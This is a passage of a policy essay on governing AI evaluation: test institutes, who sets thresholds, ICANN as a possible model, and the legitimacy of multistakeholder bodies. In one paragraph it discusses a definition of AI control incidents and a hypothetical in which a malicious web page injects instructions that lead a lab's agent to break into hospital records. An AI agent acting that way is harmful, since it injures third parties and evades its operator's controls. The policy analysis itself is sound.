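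The Network was quick, but its task was easy. It has ten members, its guidance is not binding, and it could build on NIST's January draft. It also left out the interpretation of results, where members would have been most likely to disagree. The EU's process had nearly a thousand participants, yet its drafters took only about two months longer to write a text that covers reporting, procedure and some consequences. On this evidence, a broad process needn't be much slower than a technical one if independent experts write the text and a legal deadline is approaching.

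NIST and two security agencies also worked quickly. On 16 October, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, they published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### Choosing thresholds by default

Critics say that testers who confine themselves to measurement still end up making policy. The October practices, for example, define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. An action caused by an attacker's hidden message counts as instructed. So if a malicious web page tricked a lab's agent into breaking into a hospital's records, the case would generally fall outside the definition. This makes sense for engineers who want to know whether the agent itself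 went astray. But if a legislature borrowed the definition for a law on incident reports, that law might not require the lab to report the break-in.

If the institutes publish the only well-tested procedure for measuring hacking ability, a political body that sets a threshold for that ability will probably define it in terms of that procedure, including the token budget and number of attempts that the testers chose.

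Putting measurement first is also difficult, because the first step in the Network's guidance is to decide what the test is for. The French member institute goes further, advising testers with few resources to start by working out which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A tester can hardly do that for a threshold that nobody has discussed. Supporters can reply that a rough test would lead to a provisional threshold and then a better test. This is probably how it would go, but then the people who set thresholds need to be involved from early on. Supporters also rarely say how good measurement has to be before the politics can start. European regulation has already started, and the EU Code requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and valid outside the test setting.

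*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* is unusually explicit about the trade-off between speed and legitimacy. Of the three possible groups of countries it compares, a small group of like-minded countries with safety institutes scores high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, while a globally inclusive group scores the reverse. It gives safety thresholds as its example of a standard that suits the small group, because like-minded countries have a similar tolerance for risk. But people in other countries would live with the same models without having had a say in the thresholds.

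The institutes also answer to governments with their own interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and that it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values". That is normal for a government agency, but a lab in China would not regard the results as neutral. Governments can also obstruct each other's testers. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

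Supporters answer that a tester's dependence on government matters less if somebody else makes the rules. Australia plans to separate the two jobs. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory rules for frontier labs, including a duty to allow independent evaluation, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Testers could also limit their influence over thresholds by testing each model under several procedures, such as with one attempt and with ten, or with a small and a large budget, and publishing all the results. The people setting the threshold would then see how much the results depend on the procedure. This would cost more, and politicians might still ask the testers which score to use.

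The Australian announcement doesn't settle who would choose the thresholds. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no specific thresholds for which companies or models the rules cover, and leaves the details to consultation and drafting. If the consultation doesn't produce a clear answer, it will be easiest for the regulator to ask the institute.

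## Could a body built like ICANN make rules for AI evaluation?

When a regulator asks its government's test institute to pick a threshold, technical staff who answer to one country make the decision. Companies and civil society share in the decisions at ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), which since 1998 has made rules that bind companies in most of the world without a treaty. In a July 2024 op-ed quoted by Axios (2024), Sam Altman called ICANN a "potential model" for governing AI.

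### Where ICANN's power comes from

The domain name system converts names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use to reach each other. The root zone is a small file that lists every ending (.org, .com, .uk and about 1,400 others) and the servers responsible for it. To find example.org, a computer queries a root server for the location of the .org servers, then queries those servers. If an ending is missing from the root zone, almost nobody can reach names that use it. ICANN coordinates the contents of the root zone, allocates blocks of internet addresses to five regional organisations and keeps the lists of technical codes that internet standards rely on.

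ICANN gets its bargaining power from controlling which domain endings are added to the root, the internet's master list of endings. The US government's plan for ICANN included setting policy on when to add new ones, as Kehl (2015) told Congress. A company that wants to run a generic ending such as .shop must first sign a contract with ICANN. The company, called a registry, sells names through registrars such as GoDaddy, which also need a contract with ICANN. Registrars put some of ICANN's rules into their own terms for customers. Somebody who buys a .shop name in Nairobi therefore agrees to ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes, even if they have never heard of ICANN.

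A registrar that loses its ICANN contract can no longer sell names in the domain endings the contract covers. In April 2026 ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars that had not fixed earlier breaches, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

The chain of contracts has a gap because ICANN's policies for generic endings don't bind the national operators of two-letter endings such as .uk and .de. Germany's .de, with many millions of names, does not use ICANN's trademark procedure.

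No law requires anyone to use ICANN's root list of domain endings. Anyone can publish a rival list, and several people have. Chris McElroy, in the discussion under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, complains that ICANN sold endings that others had already created on such lists. But names on a rival list work only for users who change their settings. Website owners want everyone to be able to reach them, so nearly everyone stays with the same root.

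Twelve organisations voluntarily run the servers that publish the root zone. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who kept the early lists, recruited the original group informally in the late 1980s, without contracts or payment, according to APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025). The operators still pay their own costs, and there is no agreed way to remove one.

### From a proposal to a contract clause

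A new policy for generic endings goes through these steps:

1. A council of registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial groups asks ICANN's staff for a report on the issue. The staff also check that the topic lies within ICANN's mission.
2. The council votes on whether to begin, and writes a charter that limits the questions.
3. A working group publishes an initial report, takes public comments and writes a final report.
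4. The council votes on the recommendations. If a supermajority approves them, ICANN's board can refuse only by a vote of more than two-thirds.
5. Before it acts, the board gives at least 21 days' notice and lets people comment. If the policy raises public policy concerns, it also asks a committee of governments for its opinion.
6. ICANN's staff turn the policy into detailed requirements, which every registry and registrar has to follow.

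Companies under contract with ICANN don't need to sign each new policy, because their contracts already oblige them to follow future policies on a set list of topics. The EU Code and the Paris Call include no such commitment, so labs signed only texts they had already read. Under an ICANN-style contract, a lab would promise to follow test procedures that a committee had not yet written. That would be a big promise, but a standard probably needs it if its benchmarks can go out of date in 18 months.

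ICANN's process is too slow for such benchmarks. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the Governmental Advisory Committee, traces an attempt to make registrars do more about malicious domain names. A small team recommended a narrow policy in October 2022. The council asked for an issue report in August 2025, and a working group first met in March 2026. The group hopes to publish its initial report by February 2027, more than four years after the recommendation. Yet the idea is fairly simple. A registrar that receives a complaint about one domain would have to investigate the same customer's other domains, as webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) explains.

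### The end of American supervision

For its first 18 years, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which also had to approve each change to the root zone, and other governments resented this. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech scholar who took part in many of the arguments. Mueller thinks Washington kept control partly because few people trusted ICANN to be accountable. ICANN had let internet users elect some of its directors, but abolished the elections after critics won seats. Pressure on Washington to give up control grew after the Dubai conference of 2012, and again in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

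In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its role in overseeing ICANN if ICANN reformed itself. Senator Ted Cruz and others objected that Russia and China would gain control, but the government's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. *Multistakeholder Regulation* says this left ICANN to regulate "without any direct federal oversight". The groups that make up ICANN's community can now jointly reject its budget or remove its directors, and the decisions of outside review panels are binding.

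Mueller considers the result a success. Internet Governance Project's *New Book* (2025), a summary of his book from the research group he runs, argues that ICANN has insulated the internet's registries from geopolitical power struggles. ICANN's refusal in 2022 to remove Russia's .ru from the root at Ukraine's request is good evidence of this. Such neutrality suits a body that manages internet addresses, but a body that evaluates AI models has to be willing to find a model dangerous, even if that hurts a powerful country's leading lab.

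### What ICANN may not do

ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* records that the 2016 reform also added limits on ICANN's mission. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) state that, outside its express mission, ICANN may not "impose rules and restrictions on" services that use domain names "or the content that such services carry or provide". They also state that ICANN "does not hold any governmentally authorized regulatory authority".

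A critic on CircleID called these commitments "riddled with exceptions". For instance, nobody can use the new limits to challenge contracts that were in force on 1 October 2016. ICANN can also enforce "public interest commitments", promises that a registry makes in its own contract. *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture* describes how some content-related terms entered the contracts at governments' request, after ICANN had launched its programme of new domain endings and outside the normal policy process.

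The limits have held against one open attempt to loosen them. In December 2023 ICANN consulted on whether applicants for new domain endings should be able to make commitments that regulate content, which might have required a change to the bylaws. The governments' committee declined to support the change, and Murphy (2024), in *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead*, judged it very unlikely to go ahead.

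An AI body could have a similar clause that let it write test procedures but not set thresholds. Judging by ICANN, the clause would be fairly good at stopping an open bid for more power, but worse at stopping the gradual addition of extra promises to individual contracts. Four disputes show how ICANN came to decide matters well beyond the technical management of a list.

### Trademarks

In the 1990s, people registered domain names that matched well-known brands and offered to sell them to the brands' owners. In June 1998, the US government asked the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, to suggest a remedy. ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in August 1999, and the first complaint arrived that December, about 18 months after the government's request.

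A trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. One or three private panellists decide the case, usually on written submissions and within about two months. The only remedies are to cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner. The registrar does this by changing a record, so ICANN needs no help from police or a court. The holder can block the transfer by filing a lawsuit within ten business days.

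The policy is still used in more than 6,000 cases a year at the UN agency alone, but many domain holders think it favours trademark owners. In 2001 the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won 83% of cases with one panellist and 60% with three. Some of the gap may arise because holders with stronger cases are more willing to pay for three panellists. Cohen (2024), who invests in domain names and so has a stake in the rules, wrote on an ICANN mailing list that such disputes are "ill-suited for a technical body". ICANN began reviewing its trademark protections in 2016 but left the UDRP for a later phase, and the earlier phase took more than four years.

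The UDRP is the most encouraging of the four cases for an AI body because it enforced a rule with serious consequences across borders. It worked because it targeted one narrow kind of bad conduct, let parties still go to court, and used a penalty that could be imposed through the chain of contracts alone. An AI body might use a similar process for disputes over whether a lab followed the agreed test procedure, and remove the lab's report from a public register if it had not.

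### The .amazon application

In 2012 Amazon applied to run the domain ending .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected because the name also belongs to a region and its people. In 2013 the governments' committee advised ICANN to refuse, and in 2014 the board did so. Amazon asked for an independent review. In 2017 the panel ruled two to one that the board had deferred to the governments without judging for itself whether their objection had merit.

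The board then spent two years encouraging Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon region to agree, but they never did. ICANN went ahead anyway, which left the countries dissatisfied, and .amazon entered the root in 2020, eight years after the company applied.

The parties to the .amazon dispute disagreed about whether a company's trademark should outweigh a shared geographical name, and ICANN had no agreed principle for deciding. The domain would have worked technically as well as any other. A threshold for AI models would raise the same sort of question, with more at stake and less time, since a lab is unlikely to wait eight years to release a model.

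### Registration data

For many years anyone could look up the name, address, email and phone number of a domain's owner in a public directory called WHOIS, because ICANN's contracts required registrars to collect and publish them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, made this legally risky. Eight days earlier, ICANN's board adopted a temporary rule that let registrars hide most personal details. The contracts allow the board to impose such a rule in an emergency for up to a year.

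ICANN also sued a German registrar that planned to stop collecting some of the data, and courts in Bonn and Cologne refused to order the registrar to continue. A contract with ICANN couldn't make a company collect data if the GDPR didn't allow it.

A permanent policy took much longer. ICANN started an "expedited" process in 2018, and the resulting policy took full effect in August 2025. The process also produced a plan for a central system through which police, security researchers and trademark lawyers could request hidden details. ICANN's staff estimated in 2022 that running it would cost $14 million to $107 million a year, and ICANN launched a simpler trial service the following year. Fraud investigators complain that they have lost a valuable tool, while privacy advocates think the old directory should never have been public. In 2026 the governments' committee was still asking for faster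 checks that owners' contact details are correct.

An AI body would face the same limit. A lab's promise to give it early access to new models would be worth little if the lab's government then forbade that access. The White House's reported request to withhold new models from British testers may have come close to such a ban.

### Malware and phishing

In November 2022 registries and registrars themselves proposed clearer contract duties to act against abuse of the domain name system. ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024) lists their conditions, including that the new duties would not cover website content or access to registration data. ICANN agreed and negotiated the text with them. The duties took effect on 5 April 2024, about 17 months after the proposal, which is quick for ICANN.

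The draft moved quickly partly because it bypassed the community's policy process. The public could comment on it, but only the companies that would have to obey it could vote on it before it went to the board. Registrars voting in favour had to account for 90% of all registered domains, after an adjustment to spread the voting weight more evenly, and not voting counted as a no.

A rule like this gives large companies a veto. Suppose five labs had shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%, and a new evaluation duty needed approval from labs holding 90%. If the lab with 12% refused, support could reach only 88%, so that lab or any larger one could block the duty. The smallest lab could not, because the others would hold 92%. ICANN's amendments passed easily, but the industry had proposed them.

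The duties are narrow because ICANN defines abuse as only malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (diverting people to fake websites) and spam that delivers any of these. A registrar with good evidence of abuse must "promptly take the appropriate mitigation action(s)" needed to stop or disrupt it, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN approves domain takedown rules*. The contract doesn't define "promptly" or specify which action is appropriate, because the negotiators feared that fixed rules would punish the owners of hacked websites.

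ICANN opened 463 investigations and issued four formal notices of breach under the new rules in their first 20 months, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domain names, according to ICANN figures relayed in NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). ICANN (2026) also reported that in February 2026 it received 912 abuse complaints and closed 745 before sending a first inquiry to a registrar. These figures don't show whether most complaints were baseless or ICANN dropped them too quickly.

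Governments regard the new duties as a first step. After an ICANN meeting in October 2025, the Stimson Center reported that some participants think the narrow definition leaves gaps for scammers, while others fear censorship if ICANN goes further. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* calls for human rights safeguards in any further measures.

This case suggests that firms bound by an evaluation standard can agree quickly on a duty most of them already accept, and that they will set its limits to suit themselves. The duty to deal with phishing also resembles a rule to "test thoroughly", because both leave the difficult choices to each company.

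### When somebody challenges ICANN

A company that believes ICANN's board has broken its own bylaws can ask outside arbitrators for an independent review. In a March 2026 CircleID article, *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele used the record of these reviews to argue that ICANN's accountability fails even those who win their reviews. Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run the .africa domain and lost it to a rival the African Union supported, so she has a direct interest in the argument.

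Bekele's company won its review in 2015, when a panel found that ICANN's board had violated the bylaws, but it still didn't get .africa. The company also sued ICANN in California. Its lawyers had argued during the review that it could not go to court, and the California courts held it to that position. Bekele says evidence of staff misconduct therefore never reached a trial.

Bekele cites other cases too. Dot Registry won its review and about $235,000 in costs, but didn't get the domain endings it wanted, which included .inc and .llc. Namecheap, a registrar, won its claim that ICANN lacked transparency, but the contracts it had objected to stayed in place. She says the claimant in the .persiangulf case was legally dissolved in 2018 and nobody noticed until 2026.

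Bekele chose these cases to support her argument, and they include .amazon, where the claimant won its review and later got the domain. Still, the pattern she describes is plausible, because a panel that finds a breach of the bylaws doesn't hand over the disputed domain. She also puts the legal cost of a review in the millions of dollars. If an AI body adopted the same system, a large lab could afford to challenge a decision, but a small evaluator or charity probably could not.

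Bekele was replying to Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on the committee that picks some of ICANN's directors. She believed he had held up ICANN as a model for AI. Mok's CircleID article, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, argues nearly the opposite, as he said in a comment. Bekele then quoted a July 2024 post in which he called ICANN a "potential model". The post opens with the sentence from Sam Altman's op-ed, word for word, so Mok may only have been sharing Altman's idea.

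Bekele and Mok both oppose copying ICANN for AI, but for different reasons. Bekele objects to its record and wants a new institution that can examine the conduct of staff as well as board decisions, and that gives poorer countries a part in writing the rules. Mok thinks ICANN works reasonably well but that the circumstances of its creation were lucky. Most governments and large companies were barely interested in domain names in the 1990s, and the American government wanted to hand over a resource it controlled. Governments now see AI as a matter of economic competition and national security. Mok still draws from ICANN the lesson that civil society should be included from the beginning, and in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026) asks whether ordinary regulation could have "multistakeholder characteristics".

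### Do the same conditions hold for evaluation?

ICANN's history suggests that its success depends on four conditions. It manages one resource that everyone needs, its members all benefit if their systems are compatible, its contracts extend its rules to people it has no direct dealings with, and its remit is narrow enough for most governments to accept. Each layer of an evaluation standard meets these conditions to a different degree.

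| Condition | Terms and reporting | Test procedures | Thresholds | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared resource | Possible: a public register of models and reports | Possible in part: a bank of secret questions | No | Only if a law creates one |
| Common interest in compatibility | Strong | Mixed | Weak | Very weak |
| Contract chain | Possible | Possible | Possible, if labs accept limits in advance | Weak, and broken for open-weight models |
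| Narrow remit | Yes | Mostly | No | No |

Evaluation has nothing like the DNS root, because a model can run without being on anybody's list. A public register could provide some of the same benefit by giving each version of a model an identifier and attaching its test reports. Labs often update a model without changing its name, so customers can't always tell which version a report describes. A bank of secret test questions would be harder to replace than a register, since a lab that wanted a comparable score would have to go to whoever held the questions. But a government can write its own questions, as NIST has done for its blind tests, so no single organization would have the only bank.

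Labs also need compatibility less than browser makers do, and a lab that invents its own test procedure may even get a flattering score. But labs share an interest in common reporting, because one report could then satisfy several governments.

A contract chain for AI could run from the body to the lab, then to the cloud companies and app makers that resell the lab's models, and finally to their customers. This would work for duties such as reporting incidents. The chain would not reach a lab that refused to sign, just as ICANN's policies don't reach Germany's .de domain. It would also end when a lab released a model's weights, because anyone could then copy the model without agreeing to anything.

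A body built like ICANN could keep to a narrow remit when defining terms, and mostly when setting procedures, although the choice of procedure can shift a threshold. Setting a threshold is a political judgement. Mueller, who admires ICANN, told Hendrix that purely private multistakeholder institutions don't seem able to impose hard regulation on AI.

### Standards that spread without contracts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's technical standards and has no contracts to enforce them. Anyone can join its mailing lists. It has no formal members and doesn't settle disputes by vote, so each group's chair judges whether there is "rough consensus". It publishes its standards for free, and companies decide whether to use them. Most do, because a device that doesn't follow the common protocols can't communicate with others.

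The IETF has less success getting a standard adopted when one party does the work and others benefit. Since 2000 it has recommended that network operators block outgoing traffic with a forged return address, which attackers use to overwhelm websites. This work mostly protects people on other networks, and about 25 years later, many networks still let forged traffic out.

Evaluation standards differ in how much they benefit the organizations that adopt them. Testers benefit directly from shared software and a common log format, because they can run each other's tests and read each other's transcripts. Several evaluators already use Inspect, the open-source testing software that AISI released in 2024, though nothing obliges them to. A threshold is more like the rule on forged addresses, because the lab bears the burden of holding back a model and most of the people this protects are strangers.

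Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously* (Alexander Mueller, not Milton), argue for governing AI through voluntary standards written in open processes that many kinds of participants can join. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is out of reach. The approach seems right for terms, reporting and many procedures, but the forged addresses are a reason to doubt it for thresholds.

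An ICANN-like body could handle terms and reporting fairly easily, although an IETF-like one might do so faster and with less bureaucracy. The ICANN-like body could also maintain test procedures and the register, and settle disputes about whether a lab had followed the rules. For these tasks, it should be able to bind companies to future rules, as ICANN can, but a small technical group should update the tests to avoid ICANN's delays. It could not set thresholds or impose consequences on its own, because labs that disliked a decision could leave without losing anything.

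### What could stand in for the root?

To do more, the body would need to control something labs can't do without. Mark Datysgeld, replying to McElroy's article, lists compute supply, distribution platforms and compliance regimes as possible chokepoints, but doubts that any will be tight enough. He points out that people can already download capable models and run them at home, so they can avoid any rule the large platforms adopt.

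The few companies that sell computing power could refuse to host a model without a proper evaluation report, and most labs need them. But Google, for example, both rents out computing and develops frontier models, so it would be enforcing the rule against its competitors and could still host its own models whatever the body decided. Banks, hospitals and insurers could also insist on models from the register, so that a lab would lose sales by staying off it. That might make labs publish reports, but it probably wouldn't make them delay a major release. The closest substitute for the root is access to a national market, which only a government can withhold.

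A body with such a chokepoint would also have to be able to use it. ICANN can terminate eleven registrars in a month because there are thousands of others, and it can move the customers' domain names to one of them. Punishing Verisign, which runs .com and its more than 150 million names, would be much harder. A frontier lab is much more like Verisign than like a small registrar, since hospitals, software companies and government departments may depend on its models. The body would therefore need penalties smaller than expulsion, such as withdrawing its approval from one new model but not from the lab's older ones. That works only before the release, when no customer yet depends on the new model and nobody outside the lab has a copy.

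## Who sits, who votes and whether that makes a body legitimate

A lab that lost money because a body withheld approval from its new model would want to know who had given the body that right. The body could answer that labs held some of its seats. It would need a different answer for people without a seat, such as patients in a hospital that a hacker might attack with the model's help.

### Where a right to decide comes from

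*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and impose consequences for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. People can trust a bad institution because they know little about it, or distrust a good one.

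Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, explains that people who think a government is legitimate feel obliged to follow its rules even when a rule hurts them and they could easily avoid the penalty. He distinguishes two sources of this belief. Input legitimacy comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's common problems, and from safeguards against the abuse of power. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process between input and output, specifically whether decision-makers answer for what they do, publish information, work efficiently and listen to organised groups. Schmidt (2012) points out that if this process is biased or corrupt,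 people have reason to doubt the input and the output too.

The EU's Code of Practice did fairly well on input legitimacy for a technical text, since nearly a thousand participants could comment, although none could vote. Its throughput legitimacy was weaker because the Commission held separate workshops for model providers. Its output legitimacy is still unknown and will depend on whether the required tests identify dangerous models.

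Scharpf argues that a policy needs more legitimacy the more it threatens people's interests. Buchanan and Keohane give the easy case of a rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. Once the rule exists, self-interest keeps most people to it, and nobody asks whether it is legitimate. A common format for test reports is a similar case, but a threshold needs more legitimacy because people disagree about it on moral grounds.

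Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on the communities that have to accept an institution's authority. Engineers may accept a test procedure because it gives reliable results, while people affected by a model that a body has judged safe enough may care more about who made the judgement.

### Legitimacy without a world election

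No world electorate exists to choose the members of an international AI body. Scharpf notes that majority rule needs a political community, not just a random collection of people. Unelected central banks and regulators make binding decisions, but an elected legislature sets their purposes and can take away their independence. An international AI body would have no such legislature above it.

Buchanan and Keohane consider three simple tests for global institutions and reject them all. Consent from states isn't enough, because many governments don't represent their people, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Consent from democracies is better, but each democracy answers to its own citizens and may neglect foreigners. Equal votes for everyone in the world are out of reach. They propose a more complicated standard, which asks for:

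- the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights
- no persistent serious injustice, benefits that no feasible alternative would do much better at providing, and conduct that matches the institution's declared goals and procedures
- enough openness for outsiders to check all this and to challenge the goals themselves

The last condition is especially important because outsiders can rarely judge an institution's results directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to someone buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car, the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong.

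An evaluation body would sometimes have good reasons to refuse outside checks of its work. It has to keep its held-out test questions from the labs, and detailed findings about biological weapons from nearly everyone. It could let a few vetted outsiders rerun its tests, and publish old questions when it retired them, but its critics would still have to trust the vetting.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote mainly about intergovernmental institutions, so the first condition needs adapting for a body in which states hold only some of the seats. Their remarks on accountability apply directly. They observe that the World Bank has been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could be accountable to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way, and strict reporting to them would not help anyone else.

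### ICANN and ITU side by side

ICANN and ITU have each had decades to settle who may take part and how.

| | ICANN | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone can attend meetings and join most policy working groups; 184 governments and 41 observer organisations sit on its governments' committee | 194 member states, plus more than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations |
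| Who votes | 16 voting directors on the board; councils of companies and non-commercial groups on policy | Member states, with one vote each, on treaties, budgets and leaders |
| What governments can block | Nothing outright; the board needs 10 of 16 votes to reject their consensus advice | Any decision, if enough of them vote against it; each can also refuse to sign a treaty |
| What companies and civil society can do | Propose, draft and vote on policy, and choose some directors | Help draft technical standards, without a vote on treaties, budgets or leaders |
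| Fees | Free to take part; registries and registrars provide most of the budget | States choose how much to contribute; a large company recently paid about 32,000 Swiss francs a year to join the standards sector, and universities and small firms paid much less |
| Documents | Drafts, public comments and mailing lists are mostly open | Finished standards are free; most working papers require a member's login |
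| Appeals | Reconsideration by the board, or a binding outside review | A 12-member board considers disputes over radio frequencies; states can take treaty disputes to arbitration; companies need a government to act for them |

ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee describes its job as advising the board on public policy, especially where ICANN's work may conflict with national law. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* explains that if no government formally objects to the advice, the board can reject it only with at least 60% of its votes, and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept. The board has 16 votes, so rejection takes 10 directors.

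Before the 2016 reform, a simple majority of 9 directors could reject governments' advice. ICANN had proposed a two-thirds rule in 2014, which would have required 11. DCA Trust, the organisation behind Sophia Bekele's bid for .africa, argued against it in *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (CircleID, 2014). The dispute was therefore over two extra votes, and the compromise added one. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that the main burden of refusing is the delay, the written reasons, the negotiations and the risk that governments will pass their own laws. The outlet has links to a company that trades internet addresses and dislikes ICANN's system, but the argument is sound. ICANN did overrule governments in 2011, when it approved .xxx for pornography.

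The rule also gives each government a veto over the others, because one formal objection prevents a consensus and the advice then loses its special protection. In the .amazon dispute, the committee could advise refusal only after the United States stopped objecting. If an AI body used the same rule, a single government could protect its own labs from advice that all the others supported.

ICANN divides the selection of its board among several groups to keep any one of them from controlling it. A nominating committee chooses eight of the sixteen directors, three councils choose two each, representatives of individual internet users choose one, and the chief executive has the last seat. The bylaws limit how many directors can come from one region and require the committee to seek diversity of geography, culture and skills.

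Geography counts for more at ITU. The 48-seat council elected in November, which governs ITU between its main conferences, has 13 seats each for Africa and Asia-Australasia, 9 for the Americas, 8 for Western Europe, 5 for Eastern Europe and northern Asia, and none for civil society (Business News This Week, 2026). Tuvalu's vote at the main conference counts as much as India's, which gives small countries a real say but is hard to defend as equality between people.

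### How far people trust ICANN

Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, measured ICANN's sociological legitimacy through two surveys. Between October 2018 and July 2019 they interviewed 467 insiders: all 30 people who had sat on the board from 2015 to 2018, 132 staff, and 305 randomly chosen participants in its policy work. They also surveyed 62 informed outsiders, who were active in internet governance elsewhere. Respondents rated their confidence from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

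The board averaged 3.00 and the staff 3.11. Ordinary participants averaged 2.45 and the informed outsiders 2.18, so confidence fell with distance from the centre. Both groups also rated other organisations:

| Average confidence (0–4) | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
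| Internet Governance Forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Jongen and Scholte correctly conclude that their sample clearly prefers arrangements with a smaller role for states. But the sample may underrepresent people who prefer ITU's way of working, since they are more likely to spend their time at ITU. The outsiders, drawn from regular attendees of the Internet Governance Forum, gave ITU a much higher score than the insiders did. The researchers did not ask ITU's delegates, whose answers might have reversed the ranking.

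Insiders' confidence in ICANN did not differ much by group. Government participants averaged 2.58, the domain name industry 2.45 and civil society 2.39, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants from sub-Saharan Africa (2.72) and from South and East Asia (2.83) were more confident than Europeans (2.42). Jongen and Scholte had expected the reverse, because Europeans and North Americans dominate the meetings. They suggest that ICANN's spending on participation from under-represented regions may have helped.

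The other survey covered 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society, most of them in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Of those surveyed, 49.7% had no opinion of ICANN. The rest gave it an average confidence score of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. That put it fifth of fourteen institutions, just behind the UN and ahead of the other two multistakeholder schemes on the list, which certify forests (1.6) and diamonds (1.4). Average confidence was far lower in South Africa (1.29) and the Philippines (1.27) than in the United States (1.93), and civil society leaders were the least confident of any sector.

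ICANN's efforts to include people seem to have worked on those it reached, and hardly at all on everyone else. After twenty years, half of the world's leaders in the sample couldn't rate it. An AI standards body would probably get noticed more easily, including for its mistakes.

Confidence is also a poor guide to fairness. Jongen and Scholte (2022) found that participants who saw inequality at ICANN did not trust the organisation less as a result. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, a further analysis of the same 467 interviews, found that higher ratings of ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance were in many cases associated with greater confidence, though people's own circumstances mattered too. An AI body designed to win trust could apparently leave many inequalities in place, which is a reason not to use trust as the only measure.

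### Who turns up

Lu Heng, who runs LARUS, a company that leases internet addresses, accuses bodies like ICANN of treating attendance as a mandate. He writes in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* that 2,195 people attended ICANN's March 2026 meeting, 1,517 in person, and that the average session had 47 people in the room. The ICANN committee that speaks for individual internet users has 15 members, for billions of users. Holding a vote doesn't necessarily bring broad participation either. At RIPE NCC, which allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, 5.3% of eligible members voted in May 2025 (1,039 of 19,713).

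Heng distinguishes a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who can authorise it. He wants the principals to be those who bear the loss, which for internet addresses means the network operators, including his own customers. For AI, this test doesn't identify a single principal, because the lab bears the loss if a standard delays a safe model, while people outside the lab bear it if the standard lets a dangerous one through. Heng's advice to keep central decisions narrow is more useful, since his complaint applies less strongly to a body that only fixes a log format than to one that sets thresholds.

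Pari Esfandiari, replying under the article, agreed that participation alone doesn't create legitimacy, but thought institutions could earn it through better representation, accountability and fair procedure. Evan Leibovitch, who has long taken part in ICANN's user groups, is less hopeful. He called multistakeholderism at ICANN "a smokescreen to enable an industry to regulate itself", and said that people discussing new institutions prefer separate commercial and governmental bodies that depend on each other (Leibovitch, 2025). His example is aviation, where airlines have a trade association and governments have a UN agency.

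### The record in other industries

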